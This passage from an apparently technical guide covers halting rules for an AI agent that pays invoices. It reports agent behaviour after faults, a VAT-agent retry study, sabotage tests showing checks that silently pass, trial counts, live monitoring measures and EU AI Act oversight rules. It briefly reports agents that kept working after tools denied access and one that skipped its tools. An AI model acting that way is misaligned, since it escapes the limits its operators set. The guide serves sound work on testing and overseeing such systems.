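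The agents' behavior after a failure is more useful for designing the rule. The agents next called a different tool in 57% of cases, retried the same tool in 21%, and stopped calling tools and wrote an answer in 22%. In the reasoning the researchers examined, agents never worked out whether a fault was lasting or temporary. They usually guessed that they had formatted the request badly and tried a small variation. One agent noted that all three of its tools had denied access and that it could perhaps stop, then kept going until it ran out of turns. The longest run of retries on a failing tool was 12.

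In the invoice pipeline, a rate limit and a withdrawal both start with an error, but retrying only helps with the rate limit. The harness should tell them apart using the error code and a limit on how long it keeps trying. The operator has to test both faults, because a harness that gives up at the first error would pass the withdrawal test but fail the rate-limit test. The experiment can't show how agents handle brief faults, because only 9 of its 1,905 faults were brief.

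The scoring also gave good halts low marks, as some other agent benchmarks do. One agent that told the user its map tool was unavailable and offered another approach scored zero on every measure. Another skipped its tools, did unit conversions from memory, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. If the operator's test rewards completed batches, the team will gradually tune the pipeline to pay invoices it should hold.

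### Where retrying was enough

Some faults don't need a halt. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tested agents that work out the value-added tax on cross-border sales. This takes five decisions, such as which country's rules apply and who owes the tax. In one arrangement a single agent did all the work, and in the others ordinary code assigned the work to one, two, three or five workers and retried any step that failed.

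Santos ran 40 invented cases five times in each arrangement, first normally and then with one of three faults: a worker timed out once, the shared tax-rate table failed once and then recovered, or Santos replaced one step's record with a wrong one in the correct format. The results table shows the share of cases with the right final answer.

| Arrangement | No fault | Timeout | Rate table fails | Wrong record |
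|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 73.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 31.0% |

Retrying the failed part was enough for the timeouts and the failed table. Most of the differences could be due to chance. The exception is that the single worker did much *better* after a timeout. It redid the whole case about twice more, using nearly three times the normal number of tokens, and the checks rejected some of the bad attempts. Santos treats this result as exploratory.

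The wrong record was far more damaging. At least 88% of those runs still passed the format and consistency checks, and the later workers built on the mistake. Performance fell most in the arrangements that had done best without faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern across five agent set-ups, which passed 92% of the tests with failed tool calls but about 48% of those with bad data.

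Santos calls the recovery "localized fallback", but the same model was trying again, so the result is evidence for retries, not for switching to a weaker model. The faults were also mild, since the rate table failed in only 8 of the 40 cases and worked again on the next call. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen in an hour-long outage. The program that generated the cases also supplied the correct answers, and all the agents used one inexpensive model. An invoice pipeline can reasonably retry a brief timeout without alerting anyone, as long as the call doesn't send money. The unlabelled swap is much more like the wrong record, and retries offer little protection there.

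### Breaking the checks on purpose

A check can look healthy because nothing is wrong or because it isn't running. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, 67 automated checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu's team found them when it deliberately broke the system to test a new check, and the check still passed. In another case, a tool added a validation step to eight programs but left out a line that the step needed. The step crashed in all eight, and the surrounding code skipped it and carried on.

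Wu now requires this kind of sabotage for every new check. For the invoice harness, the operator could delete the model's name from a response, put a subtotal in a record, or remove a purchase order, and confirm that each change blocks the payment. The operator should then undo the change and confirm that payments resume, because a check that blocks everything would pass the first half of the test.

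Test software can fail silently too. One set of Santos's runs was supposed to use a specially tuned prompt, but someone had skipped the tuning, and the software used the ordinary prompt without warning. Santos reran the tests and changed the software to stop with an error in that case. In an early version of the timeout test, the worker never received its task, so every run failed and the agents looked much worse than they were.

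Even working checks mostly catch failures that somebody has already thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have prevented them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, though they might have given a partial warning in two. In 12 cases, nobody had considered that kind of failure. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu's team graded its own work, and the incidents were by definition ones that its checks had missed, which partly explains why none was fully preventable.

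The grid of faults has the same weakness, since it contains only events that somebody listed. The operator therefore still needs a cap on total payments. The operator should also add each real incident to the grid, and rerun the whole grid whenever the models, instructions or harness change.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the harness misses a share $p$ of the faults that should make it halt. If trials are independent, the chance that it misses none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, the operator needs enough clean trials that this chance is at most 5%:

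$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For a rate of 1%, this gives $n = 299$. The table also shows how many trials the operator needs if the harness misses once.

| To show that the missed-halt rate is below | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If the operator runs each of the 20 combinations three times and the harness always responds correctly, the 60 clean trials suggest that the average rate of wrong responses across the grid is below 5%. The rate for a single combination could be much higher. For example, three clean trials of the unlabelled swap just before a payment are consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%.

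Ordinary code compares the model names, so a handful of tests for each kind of response should be enough. Most of the trials should test for unlabelled swaps, because catching one depends on which mistakes the weaker model makes. These trials should use different invoices, because 299 replays of one batch are far from independent. Each trial can start from a checkpoint saved shortly before the payment to keep the cost down.

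How low the miss rate must be depends on how often the fault occurs. If a real downgrade happens every two months, a 5% miss rate means one missed halt about every three years, and a 1% rate means one about every 17 years. A company that caps its payments could probably accept a 5% miss rate.

### Measures for live use

Once the pipeline is running, the operator can follow five measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
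|---|---|
| Fallback rate | Requests on which another model took over, divided by all requests |
| Share of actions in degraded mode | Payments made while a replacement or reduced plan was in use, divided by all payments |
| Missed-halt rate | Faults that should have caused a halt but didn't, divided by all faults that should have |
| Spurious-stop rate | Halts when continuing would have done no harm, divided by all halts |
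| Time to notice | Time from the start of the fault to the first alarm or block |

The fallback rate can understate a problem that the share of actions in degraded mode shows more clearly. Suppose the company pays 2,000 invoices a month in batches of 80, and a classifier declines the twentieth invoice in two batches. The fallback rate is 0.1%. But if the API sends the rest of each conversation to the weaker model, and the harness lets it continue, that model reads 122 invoices, or about 6% of the total.

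Missed halts are the hardest to count because the operator may never learn of them. A month with none recorded could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed. Regular tests and a clerk's review of paid invoices together give a better estimate than live records.

To identify spurious stops, the operator can let the replacement finish the halted batch in simulation and check whether any wrong payment would have gone through. If none would have, the stop was spurious, although it may still have been sensible given the information the harness had. The operator should judge the rule over many halts, and should also look at missed halts, because loosening the checks will always reduce spurious stops.

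The average time to notice can hide the failures that matter most, so the operator should report the longest times too. Wu found that silent failures took 10 to 100 times as long to notice as to repair. For payments, it also helps to count how many went out before the alarm.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions that bear on stopping rules for systems it classes as high-risk. A pipeline that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but a system that decides who is eligible for public housing grants could be.

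Under *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the Act permits a backup model but doesn't require one. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries, and an automatic halt fits that description well.

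Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must declare the accuracy level. These requirements may matter more for model swaps than the wording on backups does, because a system that continues with a weaker model may no longer meet its declared accuracy.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which covers human oversight, says that people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This lets a person stop the system, but it doesn't require the system to stop itself when its model changes.

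Neither provision applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

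Until the others arrive, a builder has to decide what counts as adequate evidence. A good test for Article 14 would have someone press the stop button at awkward moments, including after the bank transfer but before the ledger entry, and check whether the system is left in a safe state.
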